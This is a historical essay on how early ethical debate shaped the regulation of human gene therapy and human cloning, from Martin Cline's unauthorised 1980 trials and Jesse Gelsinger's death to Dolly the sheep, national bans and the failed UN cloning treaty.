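The overeager doctor who appeared eight years later was Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding a working haemoglobin gene to bone marrow cells. The fullest account is Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for a federal bioethics commission.

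In May 1979, Cline asked UCLA's review board for research on human subjects to approve a gene therapy experiment. His evidence came from mice whose bone marrow he had destroyed with radiation and replaced with treated cells. He had also given the mice a drug that killed cells without the new gene, but the gene still worked only weakly and briefly. His plan for patients left out the drug and used much less radiation, and he had not tested that version in animals. Four outside experts told the board that the experiment was premature.

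In July 1980, while the board was still deliberating, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia. The board turned him down a day after he finished in Italy. He had promised the Israeli hospital and both patients not to use recombinant DNA, and then used it. The treatment seems to have neither helped nor harmed the patients. When the NIH's resident bioethicist, John Fletcher, heard rumours and telephoned, Cline denied everything. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

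By May 1981, NIH investigators had found that Cline had broken the rules on both human subjects and recombinant DNA. He had resigned as head of his department. The NIH ended some of his grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' findings to new applications. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation mattered most, and was a fitting penalty for someone who may have been seeking fame.

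Friedmann and Roblin had identified the danger correctly but trusted local committees too much. UCLA's board reached the right decision but could not stop Cline from treating patients abroad. It had also lost time because it and the university's biosafety committee each waited for the other to act first. The existing rules on consent and prior approval were still enough to condemn him, without any new ethical principles.

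### The religious leaders' letter and *Splicing Life*

On 20 June 1980, three weeks before Cline's first treatment, the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish associations in the United States wrote to President Jimmy Carter. The Supreme Court had just allowed a patent on a living bacterium. The three leaders feared that people would try to "correct" human beings by genetic means, and wrote that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before". They complained that no government body was exercising adequate control or addressing the fundamental ethical questions.

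Carter's science adviser passed the letter to a new federal bioethics body, the President's Commission, which responded with a book-length report, *Splicing Life* (1982). The report opens by crediting the letter as the reason for the study. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Martin and Turkmendag, 2021) instead describes the study as one of the main responses to Cline. The Commission's account fits the dates better, because its staff began examining federal oversight in the summer of 1980, before Cline's treatments became public. The treatments probably made the subject more urgent and gave the Commission a concrete case.

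The Commission agreed with the religious leaders about oversight but rejected the idea that altering human genes was wrong in itself. It treated the phrase "playing God" as a useful reminder to use great powers carefully. It compared somatic therapy to an organ transplant, which also puts foreign DNA into one patient's body permanently. It wanted much closer scrutiny of changes that descendants would inherit, and of attempts to enhance healthy people.

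The Commission saw no imminent harm, but thought the issues were "better addressed in anticipation" than after something had gone wrong. It recommended that the RAC, which had so far dealt with laboratory accidents, also consider the intended uses of the technology. It also suggested making the committee independent of the NIH, which paid for most of the research, or creating a separate Genetic Engineering Commission, possibly with a majority of non-scientists. The NIH accepted the wider role for the RAC but kept control of the committee.

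### What the Points to Consider asked of applicants

In 1984 the RAC set up a working group under LeRoy Walters, the Kennedy Institute philosopher who had surveyed the ethics of IVF for the Ethics Advisory Board. People expected applications to treat patients almost at once. The Pink Sheet, a drug-industry trade publication, reported one member of the group as saying that proposals had reached the NIH or would within two to four weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Human Gene Therapy* (1984), written for Congress, records that nobody had yet asked for permission to treat a patient, but that researchers might overcome the technical barriers within a few years. The rules were ready five years ahead partly because the people who wrote them were too optimistic about the science.

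The document they produced, *Points to Consider*, contains more than a hundred questions in seven areas. Walters later condensed them into seven questions:

1. What disease do the researchers want to treat?
2. What other treatments exist?
3. What harm might the gene therapy do?
4. What good might it do?
5. How will the researchers choose patients fairly?
6. How will they obtain informed and voluntary consent?
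7. How will they protect patients' privacy?

The questions were detailed enough to be hard to answer vaguely. Applicants had to say how many of the target cells would take up the gene, how long it would keep working, and what had happened in animal studies. If the plan used a virus, the committee wanted to know whether it could spread to other people. Applicants also had to discuss any possible effect on the patient's reproductive cells.

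Much of this resembles the criteria of 1972, and there are personal links. The Commission's report cites a later essay on gene therapy by Roblin. In September 1984, Friedmann sat on the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel, which Walters chaired, while Walters's group was drafting its questions. But no source shows that the group copied from the 1972 article. Martin and Turkmendag trace the group's approach to the Belmont principles, a general federal statement on the ethics of research with human subjects. The questions about consent, risk and the choice of patients would probably have been similar if Friedmann and Roblin had never written about gene therapy.

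The clearest contribution of early work was public review at national level. Cook-Deegan argues that a hospital board struggles to refuse a local star researcher who brings in money and publicity, whereas the RAC could call on leading experts who did not depend on the applicant. Its open meetings also let reporters follow the decisions. He may have been inclined to favour this arrangement because he had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But he also admits that it was partly an accident, since the RAC had authority only because gene therapy used recombinant DNA, which was almost irrelevant to whether a trial was ethical. If Asilomar had not led to a standing committee, the Commission would have had to persuade the government to create one.

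### The first approved trial

The first approved treatment was for ADA deficiency, a rare disease in which children lack an enzyme called adenosine deaminase. Without it, toxic chemicals build up and destroy the cells that fight infection. A bone marrow transplant can cure the disease, but many patients have no suitable donor.

In 1987 French Anderson, an NIH researcher, first submitted evidence from laboratory and animal work, but reviewers found it inadequate. In 1989 the NIH allowed his group and others to put a marker gene into cancer patients' immune cells, to track the cells rather than to treat anyone. The proposal to treat ADA deficiency came next. Both a gene therapy subcommittee and the full RAC reviewed each experiment in this period (Federal Register, 1996). The FDA also had to agree.

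On 14 September 1990 doctors at the NIH treated a four-year-old girl, Ashanthi DeSilva. They took white cells from her blood, used a disabled virus to insert a working ADA gene, grew the cells in the laboratory and returned them to her. She also kept taking a new drug that supplied the missing enzyme. The drug made the trial safer, because her health did not depend on the new gene, but it also made it hard to tell how much the gene had helped.

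According to the Pink Sheet, Walters told the RAC that members of similar committees abroad regularly came to its meetings and took home what they learned. Martin and Turkmendag call the RAC's rules the de facto international standard for somatic therapy. The questions remained as an appendix to the NIH guidelines, and an FDA official suggested that his agency adopt them too, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1995).

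### The line between somatic and germline change

The main argument for treating the two kinds of change differently was that a germline mistake could pass to descendants who never agreed to the risk. The methods of the time were also poor. Researchers injected DNA into mouse embryos, but it landed at random places in the chromosomes and killed many of the embryos. Many people also feared a return of eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling heredity.

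One reason to keep the possibility open was that cystic fibrosis damages several organs at once, and correcting an embryo might protect all of them, along with any later descendants. The distinction is also not sharp. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that radiation and cancer drugs can damage patients' reproductive cells too, but doctors do not intend that damage and accept it because the patient may otherwise die.

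Campaigners wanted a stronger restriction. In June 1983 Congress received a resolution against trying to engineer specific traits into the human germline, signed by 56 religious leaders and 8 scientists and ethicists. The Pink Sheet reports that Jeremy Rifkin, the activist behind the resolution, later complained that the RAC's draft covered only somatic therapy. In 1985 another group, the Council for Responsible Genetics, asked for an outright ban. The RAC's subcommittee declined and kept a milder sentence, which said that the committee "will not at present entertain" proposals for germline changes. Cook-Deegan attributes that sentence to the ethicist James Childress.

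Several later documents took a similar position:

| Year | Document | Position on germline change |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Council of Europe, Recommendation 934 | People have a right to inherit unaltered genes, with possible exceptions for therapy |
| 1982 | *Splicing Life* | Especially close scrutiny; not a useful treatment in the near future |
| 1985 | *Points to Consider* | No proposals "at present" |
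| 1990 | Declaration of Inuyama, from an international meeting | Not in prospect "at present", but discussion should continue |
| 1992 | Clothier report, United Kingdom | Not yet, because "at present" nobody could evaluate the risks |
| 1997 | Council of Europe convention, Article 13 | Prohibited |

The repeated "at present" suggests that one committee borrowed from another, but the phrase is too common to prove it. The argument that somatic therapy resembles ordinary medicine clearly did pass from one American document to the next. The Commission made it in 1982, the Office of Technology Assessment repeated it in 1984 with a citation, and the RAC built its questions on it. Alexander Capron later wrote that the line between somatic and germline therapy had shaped the policies that followed. He had directed the Commission's staff and so was judging his own work, but the record supports his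 claim.

The European distinction had a separate origin. The Council of Europe's assembly adopted Recommendation 934 in January 1982, ten months before *Splicing Life* appeared, although Cook-Deegan presents it as an example of the Commission's influence. Lederberg had made the same distinction in 1967. Since people reached it independently at least twice, governments would probably have adopted something like it without the Commission, though perhaps later and less uniformly.

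Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine rules out genetic enhancement and germline therapy. Doctors may alter a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because this second condition covers only the aim, doctors may still use a treatment that might affect reproductive cells by accident. The assembly's 1982 text had left room for therapeutic exceptions to the right to unaltered genes, but the convention makes none for germline therapy. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has done so.

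In 1995, researchers proposed a treatment that showed the weakness of rules with fixed wording. Mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, which a child gets only from the mother. The proposal was to move the nucleus of an affected woman's egg into a healthy donor's egg. Her daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the change was heritable, but it involved none of the gene splicing that people had been debating. Cook-Deegan observes that the RAC could announce a change of policy, while German couples would need parliament to amend a criminal law. This is a good argument for flexible rules if one thinks the treatment is acceptable, but not if one wants a firm barrier. The line against germline changes held until the 2010s, when genome editing made such changes much easier.

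### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Researchers began many trials in the 1990s, and the RAC had considered 149 protocols by the end of 1996. Few patients clearly benefited. In December 1995 a panel chaired by Arno Motulsky, who had served on the President's Commission, and Stuart Orkin reviewed the field for the NIH. The panel saw extraordinary long-term potential in gene therapy but found serious shortcomings in every available method of getting genes into cells (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995). It also complained that companies were using trials to attract investors, and warned against overselling the field (Brown, *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*).

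That same month, the RAC approved a trial at the University of Pennsylvania for OTC deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. It kills many affected boys soon after birth, but some people have a milder form. To find out how much was safe, the researchers planned to give increasing doses of a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene to volunteers with mild disease, who could not expect to benefit.

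Two of the RAC's reviewers thought the trial too dangerous for people who were fairly well. The researchers had chosen adults because Arthur Caplan, the university's bioethicist, argued that parents of a dying newborn could not consent freely. Friedmann and Roblin had raised the problem of parental consent in 1972. The researchers' attempt to avoid it moved the risk to healthier people. They won approval after agreeing to put the virus into a vein instead of sending it directly to the liver. The FDA later had them return to the original route, and the RAC did not review that change.

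By then the RAC was losing its authority. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing it, arguing that it duplicated the FDA's work. After protests he kept a smaller committee to discuss new kinds of experiment in public, but from 1997 it no longer approved trials. The FDA still approved them, but mostly in private.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona who controlled his disease with diet and drugs, received one of the highest doses on 13 September 1999. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later. FDA investigators found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. They also found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers, which should have stopped the trial. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high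 doses of a similar virus, although the version given to the RAC did. The trial's leader, James Wilson, had founded a company with an interest in the research, and the university held shares in it.

The reviewers had therefore noticed the most important danger, but they approved the trial with a safeguard that did not last. The larger failure came after approval. *Points to Consider* gave the committee a thorough way to examine a plan, but could not ensure that researchers followed it or reported harm. When the NIH asked about trials using the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 promptly. In 1982, the President's Commission had listed among its concerns conflicts of interest in researchers with commercial ties, but had recommended little more than continued public debate.

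The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. Federal agencies introduced stricter monitoring, and the NIH required researchers to complete the RAC's review of new protocols before a local safety committee gave final approval. In 2005 the university and a participating hospital in Washington paid just over $1 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing. Wilson accepted restrictions on his clinical research. The early rules had kept premature experiments to a minimum when the field was small, but officials weakened them as the number of trials and the money involved grew.

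### Evans's argument that the debate narrowed

The sociologist John Evans criticised the process on different grounds. In *Playing God?* (2002) he studied which authors were influential in the debate over human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to the 1990s. At first, theologians and scientists argued about ends, such as whether people should try to direct their own evolution. Later, bioethicists increasingly argued about means. They took for granted a short list of aims, chiefly avoiding harm, doing good and respecting a patient's choices, and asked whether a technique served those aims. In his account, scientists who feared control by legislators helped cause this shift, which was not simply a result of theologians losing the argument. He argued that these scientists preferred to leave the subject to advisory commissions, which needed standards that officials could apply to everyone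 without settling deep moral disagreements.

*Splicing Life* partly fits this description. The religious leaders had asked who should determine what is good for humanity, and the Commission turned much of that into questions about consequences and oversight. Martin and Turkmendag similarly conclude that the report raised no fundamental objection to altering future generations and treated the idea mainly as premature. But the Commission also discussed what it means to be human and who should control the technology, and it wanted a permanent public body to continue that discussion. The debate narrowed most afterwards, when the RAC began judging individual trials.

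Defenders of the narrower approach can reply that it made regulation possible. A committee can find out whether a gene works in mice or whether a patient understands a consent form. It is unlikely to agree on the proper purposes of human life, and patients with fatal diseases would have had to wait while it tried. Without the narrower approach, research can be held up, as when American officials left federal funding for embryo research blocked for years. Cook-Deegan found that the RAC reviewed trials well but had little success leading a national debate, and he recommended giving the two jobs to different bodies.

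This reply justifies the RAC's narrow remit only if someone else debates the ends. Congress created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985, partly to continue the Commission's work on human genetic engineering, but it operated for only eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report. Nobody created the Genetic Engineering Commission. The American restriction on germline change therefore rested largely on the claim that it was too risky "at present", which is no reason to refuse it once the methods become safe.

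## Human cloning, 1963 to 2026

Scientists and theologians were arguing about copying people by the mid-1960s, three decades before a team in Scotland cloned the first mammal from an adult cell, a sheep called Dolly, in July 1996. By then most biologists thought such cloning was impossible or very distant, and most ethicists had turned to other subjects. Several European countries had already banned human cloning, but the United States Congress, which received a report on the subject in 1972, has never passed a ban.

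### The arguments of 1963 to 1972

Experiments on frogs started the debate. In 1952 Robert Briggs and Thomas King, in Philadelphia, moved nuclei from frog embryos into eggs without nuclei of their own, and some of the eggs became tadpoles. In the 1960s John Gurdon, at Oxford, did the same with nuclei from tadpole gut cells and raised a few adult frogs.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the most enthusiastic early supporter of human cloning. In an essay for the CIBA symposium, published in 1963, he expected societies to clone people who had excelled at something. Most would be cloned at fifty or older, once their achievements were clear, but athletes and dancers would be cloned younger. He thought gifted people often had unhappy childhoods, and suggested they spend their later years educating their own clones.

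Lederberg (1966), in *Experimental Genetics and Human Evolution*, asked why anyone who had identified a superior person should not copy that person directly, instead of risking the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. He also noted that clones could exchange organs without rejecting them. But he warned that a species that reproduced only by cloning would stop evolving, and he was exploring the idea more than campaigning for it. In his science column for The Washington Post (1967), he suggested that restoring mammals' ability to reproduce without sex might be fairly easy. Leon Kass, then a young biochemist at the NIH, complained in a letter to the newspaper that Lederberg had ignored the moral questions. The letter was one of Kass's first contributions to bioethics.

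Paul Ramsey published the fullest case against cloning in essays of 1966 and 1970. *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's official American report after Dolly, summarises five objections he made. He argued that cloning would require managed breeding to suit scientists' aims, that it would be an experiment on the unborn that could not benefit them, and that it would separate having children from the love between their parents. His other two objections were religious, that cloning would express the sin of pride and that it would be an attempt by human beings to create themselves. All but the objection about experiments would apply even if cloning were perfectly safe.

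Joseph Fletcher took the opposite view, as he had on IVF. He preferred cloning to the "genetic roulette" of sexual reproduction, and considered laboratory reproduction especially human because people choose and design it. He was willing to clone soldiers and scientists if a tyrant was doing the same. An August 1972 article in the magazine *Reason* promised immeasurable rewards if the new biology could get past "an antiquated culture".

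Kass asked whether people have a right not to be deliberately denied a unique set of genes. Identical twins also lack one and seem no worse off, but the philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1974 that clones would be in a different position. Twins start life together and neither knows what the other will become, whereas a clone starts decades later and can see what someone with the same genes has already done. Jonas thought this knowledge would take away the clone's freedom to discover their own life, and he called the right they would lose a "right to ignorance".

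In *Moving Toward the Clonal Man* (1971), an article for the *Atlantic Monthly*, James Watson argued that the public should decide about human cloning before it became possible, rather than leave the matter to scientists and doctors. He predicted that a cloned person would probably be born within twenty to fifty years, and warned that people who put off thinking about it might suddenly find they no longer had a choice. He suggested that one result of public discussion might be a worldwide declaration that human cloning was illegal. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but no human clone had been confirmed by 2021, the end of the period Watson predicted.

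These arguments reached Congress in the Congressional Research Service's 1972 report on genetic engineering, which had a section on "clonal propagation". Lederberg and Kass both commented on a draft. James McCullough, who wrote the report, observed that most of the concern came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers and not yet from the general public. He doubted that banning research was the way to prevent its political abuse. Congress did not act on cloning for another 25 years.

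### The hoax of 1978

In March 1978 the science journalist David Rorvik published *In His Image: The Cloning of a Man*. He claimed to have helped a millionaire called Max find scientists willing to clone him, and said the resulting boy was more than a year old. Rorvik offered no evidence and would not identify anyone involved.

At a House subcommittee hearing on 31 May, biologists testified that nobody knew how to clone a mammal, and Briggs doubted that anyone would ever clone an adult. The British researcher Derek Bromhall, whose work Rorvik had cited, sued for defamation. In 1981 a federal judge ruled that the book was a hoax. The publisher later settled and conceded that it no longer believed the story.

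The hearing corrected a false report but led to no policy. It probably also made cloning look like a subject for cranks, since the most prominent scientists there had testified mainly to say that it was not going to happen. Two months later Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born, and ethicists had a real technology to discuss. According to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Christian theologians then concentrated on IVF, though some Jewish scholars took up cloning.

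### Why biologists thought mammals could not be cloned

Almost every cell in the body contains the same genes, but a skin cell uses only some of them. Rossant explains in *The Science of Animal Cloning*, a paper for the commission, that the basic scientific question was whether a cell changes irreversibly as it specialises. Evidence from frogs suggested that it might. In 1975 Gurdon and two colleagues moved nuclei from the skin cells of adult frogs into eggs and obtained tadpoles, but none became a frog. Clones seemed to develop less far the older the donor was.

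Mammals were even harder to clone because their eggs are tiny. In 1981 Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe reported that they had cloned three mice from embryo cells, but nobody could repeat the experiment. James McGrath and Davor Solter tried with a more reliable method of moving nuclei, but it failed with nuclei from all but the very youngest mouse embryos. In 1984 they concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible".

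McGrath and Solter had generalised too far from mice. A mouse embryo starts using its own genes after a single division, which leaves the egg little time to reset a transferred nucleus. A sheep embryo starts a few divisions later. McGrath and Solter had also used fertilised eggs. In 1986, Steen Willadsen, working in Cambridge, reported cloning sheep from embryo cells using unfertilised eggs, and over the next ten years researchers routinely cloned sheep and cattle this way. Anyone following agricultural research could have seen that the 1984 conclusion was wrong.

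Few ethicists were following research on cloning. The President's Commission left cloning out of its 1982 study of genetic engineering. The subject returned briefly in 1993, when researchers at George Washington University split human embryos to make identical copies, though they did not copy an existing person. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, a Christian organisation opposed to cloning, blames scientists for the silence, saying they dismissed ethicists' worries for fear of a public backlash. Many scientists probably did believe that cloning was impossible. Either way, ethicists had dropped the subject because experts told them so, without having settled any of the moral questions.

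### How the Roslin team made Dolly

Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, were not trying to clone people. They wanted sheep that would produce drugs in their milk, and cloning offered a way to make consistent flocks. Their method had five steps:

1. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe in the laboratory, then starved the cells of nutrients for several days so that they stopped dividing. Campbell thought that this would make it easier for an egg to reset the nucleus.
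2. They took unfertilised eggs from ewes of another breed and sucked out the chromosomes with a fine glass tube.
3. They placed an udder cell beside each emptied egg and applied electric pulses. The pulses fused the two and also made the egg behave as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. They kept the reconstructed eggs in the tied-off oviducts of sheep for about six days.
5. They transferred the embryos that had developed normally to surrogate ewes.

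The team reconstructed 277 eggs in this way. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and 13 surrogates produced one lamb, born on 5 July 1996. The success rate was about 0.4 per cent per egg and 8 per cent per surrogate. The rate per surrogate is a better guide to what women would face in human cloning, but people usually quote the rate per egg, which makes the method look wasteful. The same paper described lambs cloned from embryo and fetal cells. Across all these experiments, the surrogates lost 62 per cent of the fetuses seen on scans, compared with about 6 per cent after natural mating.

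Dolly was not quite an exact copy, because her mitochondrial genes came from the egg, and this later mattered to lawyers.

### Bans written before Dolly

The public learned of Dolly on 23 February 1997. Two months earlier, Anne McLaren, the biologist from the Warnock Committee, had told a Council of Europe symposium that cloning by replacing a nucleus was widely regarded as unacceptable and often illegal. Knoppers's *Cloning*, another paper for the commission, reviewed the laws and official statements of the previous decade, which show that she was right. The Council of Europe's assembly had recommended forbidding human cloning in 1986, and the European Parliament had called for criminal penalties in 1989. Germany, Britain, Spain and Denmark had all passed laws intended to prevent it.

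Most of these bans were clauses in wider measures on embryos and assisted reproduction, so, like the 14-day limit, they were by-products of regulating IVF. They are still the clearest success for early work on cloning, because legislators acted when no scientist could clone an adult mammal and no clinic wanted to. Knoppers's survey contains no evidence linking the bans to Ramsey or Kass.

Some of the laws did not clearly cover the method the Roslin team used to create Dolly. The British Act of 1990 prohibited replacing the nucleus of "a cell of an embryo". That described the experiments of the early 1980s, which used fertilised eggs, but the Roslin team put the nucleus into an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. The German law covered embryos with the same genetic information as another person, and a lawyer could argue that different mitochondria made the information different. Spain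 and Denmark had prohibited creating genetically identical human beings, which covered Dolly's method and any later one. Knoppers concluded that a law should prohibit the result rather than the technique. But criminal law must also define precisely what is prohibited, and a broad ban on creating identical human beings leaves judges to decide how identical two people must be.

In November 2001 the ProLife Alliance, a British anti-abortion party, persuaded the High Court that the 1990 Act did not apply to embryos made by nuclear transfer. The party wanted to expose a gap in the law, and for a few days it seemed legal for anyone to clone a person in Britain. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later decided that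 the 1990 Act had covered such embryos after all. The 1990 Act had not anticipated nuclear transfer, but Parliament could respond quickly because it had settled the principle a decade before.

### The commission's ninety days

American officials had to start almost from nothing. On 24 February 1997, the day after the news broke, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report within ninety days. On 4 March he barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private researchers not to attempt it. His order changed little, because Congress had already stopped federal funding for creating embryos for research. Members of Congress introduced bills before the commission held its first hearing on cloning.

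Knowles used this episode to argue that American policy runs in the wrong order, with the ethical debate coming only after scientists announce a result, the public reacts, and legislators respond. This is a fair description of 1997, but an ethical debate about cloning had also taken place thirty years earlier. The United States lacked an institution to turn that debate into rules. Britain had the HFEA, whereas Congress had let its own ethics committee lapse in 1989.

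The commission concluded in its June report that it was morally unacceptable for anyone to try to create a child by nuclear transfer "at this time". It recommended a federal ban that would not cover the cloning of animals, cells or DNA and would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Its members could not agree whether cloning would still be wrong if it became safe, and left the question to further public debate.

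### What the commission took from the earlier debate

The arguments of the 1960s clearly influenced the commission's report. The report dates serious concern about human cloning to Lederberg's 1966 article. Its chapter on religion draws heavily on Campbell's *Religious Perspectives on Human Cloning* and presents Fletcher and Ramsey as the opposite ends of the debate. The commission found that the earlier theological discussions "anticipate and illuminate" much of what religious thinkers were saying in 1997. The report's ethics chapter explains Jonas's right to ignorance at length.

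Few of the original participants were involved. Ramsey and Fletcher had died, and neither Lederberg nor Watson was among the invited speakers. But Kass testified on 14 March and told the commission that he had thought about cloning on and off for more than thirty years. He objected that cloning would be an unethical experiment on the child, would burden the child's sense of identity, and would turn having children into manufacturing them. He also thought it inherently despotic, because parents would be choosing a life that someone had already lived. He ended by quoting Ramsey on what people should refuse to do. Two of the commissioners, Alexander Capron and James Childress, had taken part in the debate over gene therapy.

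The commission did not base its advice on most of these arguments. It said it had reached consensus because the technique was unsafe, citing Dolly as the one success in 277 attempts. Baptist Press reported that the members had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". Pat Mooney of the campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety for mother and embryo.

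But safety was also one of the old arguments. Kass had argued against IVF in 1971 that there was no sick patient to justify the risk, and the commission made the same point about cloning. The law professor John Robertson gave the familiar reply that the child would not otherwise exist. The commission answered that this would justify inflicting any amount of suffering on a child, as long as the child would otherwise never have been conceived. It did not credit Kass with the argument about risk, and its members could easily have worked it out from ordinary research ethics, as the MRC's referees had done for IVF.

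The commission had good reason to be cautious about the other arguments. Jonas's argument depends on a clone believing that the original's life had determined her own. That belief would be mistaken, because genes do not fix a person's character, and the commission doubted that a false belief, which other people could correct, was enough to violate anyone's rights. A defender of Jonas can answer that parents who cloned a great musician would probably expect the child to be musical, and that their expectations would weigh on the child whether or not they were right about genetics. Nobody could settle this disagreement without cloned children to study.

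Kass also argued that widespread disgust at cloning, like disgust at incest, might express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin replied that people's intuitions notoriously conflict. The history of IVF supports Macklin, since many people found it repugnant at first but accepted it within a few years. Kass admitted that some past repugnance had faded, but he gave no way to tell in advance which kind would last.

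The older literature also had not prepared people for the motives that proved hardest to judge. Haldane and Lederberg wanted to reproduce talent, and in the 1960s some geneticists hoped that cloning would protect humanity from an accumulation of harmful genes. By 1997 the second idea had disappeared from the debate, and the commission spent several pages explaining why cloning could not reproduce a genius such as Einstein. It had the most difficulty with private cases: a couple who both carry a fatal disease, a widow whose only child is dying, and parents who need a bone marrow donor for a sick child.

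Without the early debate, the commission would probably have given the same advice, because the figures from the Dolly experiment were enough to support it. Politicians in Argentina, China and Japan also moved against human cloning within weeks. The earlier work most likely made the report better informed, since nobody could have developed so many arguments in ninety days. Fiction may have done more than that work to cause the immediate public alarm. Millions of people had read *Brave New World* or seen *The Boys from Brazil*, a 1978 film about clones of Hitler, but very few had read Ramsey.

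### Why Congress and the United Nations could not agree

Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning children. But scientists also hoped to clone embryos and, after a few days, destroy them to extract stem cells that would match a patient. Supporters called this therapeutic or research cloning, and it divided people who agreed in opposing the cloning of children. Writers in the 1960s had said little about it, although Lederberg had considered organ grafts between clones.

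The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* records that Representative Vernon Ehlers introduced the first bill within days of the news and that none of the bills that followed became law. Clinton's proposal would have banned only the cloning of a child, and notes by the White House Domestic Policy Council list this narrow focus as an advantage. Abortion opponents objected that such a law would let laboratories create embryos and then require their destruction. In February 1998, a broader ban failed a procedural vote in the Senate. The House passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate approved neither.

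Kass chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which produced the next official report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). Its members unanimously recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. This time they relied not only on safety but also on concerns about identity, manufacture and the control of one generation by another, much as Kass had in 1997. On research cloning, ten members favoured a four-year moratorium and seven favoured allowing it under regulation. Kass's role is the strongest personal link between the early debate and later policy advice on cloning, but the council's recommendations led to no federal law. Some states passed their own bans, starting with California in 1997, and the FDA claimed the power to stop any attempt it had not approved.

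European governments found it easier to act because they could ban the cloning of people and leave research cloning to each country. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to its 1997 bioethics convention. The protocol prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. Having learned from Dolly, the drafters prohibited the result, whatever the technique, and defined "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear genes, so the ban still applies if the mitochondria differ. The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it.

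The American dispute recurred at the United Nations. UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a non-binding declaration against reproductive cloning in 1997. In August 2001, according to UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning*, France and Germany asked the General Assembly to take up a treaty. They wanted to ban only the cloning of children, which nearly every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning too, while Britain and several other countries refused to give it up. After more than three years the negotiators abandoned the treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. Governments had been close to agreeing on Watson's worldwide ban, but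 failed because they disagreed about research cloning, which he had not emphasised.

New science then made the dispute less urgent. In 2006 and 2007 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or an embryo. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, President Bush's funding limits encouraged such alternatives, and the NIH later spent more on these cells than on human embryonic ones. The limits may have encouraged American laboratories to take up the method, but they did not apply to Yamanaka, who worked in Kyoto.

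### Why there is no confirmed cloned child

Several people have said they would clone a human being, and a few have said they succeeded. Richard Seed, a physicist from Chicago, announced his plans in 1998. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, said a cloned girl had been born but never allowed a DNA test. The fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos claimed in 2009 to have transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a baby.

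Low success rates would explain most of this. Monkeys are the best guide to what would happen in people, and nobody cloned one by Dolly's method until a team in Shanghai reported two healthy macaques in 2018. The table compares the main results:

| Animal and donor cell | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survived infancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult cell (Dolly, 1996) | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
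| Crab-eating macaque, fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaque, adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque, fetal cells (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

With fetal cells, the 2018 team needed about 40 embryos and ten surrogates for each healthy monkey. At that rate, Zavos's 11 embryos would have produced an expected 0.3 babies. The expected number would have been lower with adult cells, which anyone wanting to copy a living person would have to use. In 2018, adult cells led to 22 pregnancies but no surviving infant. In 2019, the same institute reported five live clones of a young monkey, so the donor need not be a fetus. The rhesus result looks better, but it comes from a single birth, and the team had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo.

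In 2013, researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos that grew long enough to yield stem cells, so the early steps work in people. A rich and ruthless group could find forty embryos and ten surrogates, so low success rates make human cloning expensive and cruel but no longer show that it is impossible.

The law cannot fully explain the absence of a confirmed human clone either. The Center for Genetics and Society counts about 46 countries with formal bans, fewer than a quarter of the total, and nobody has produced a confirmed clone in the rest. But many of the countries with the best laboratories have bans, and an American team would have had to defy the FDA. Legal restrictions can work well without covering every country if few of the others have the necessary skills.

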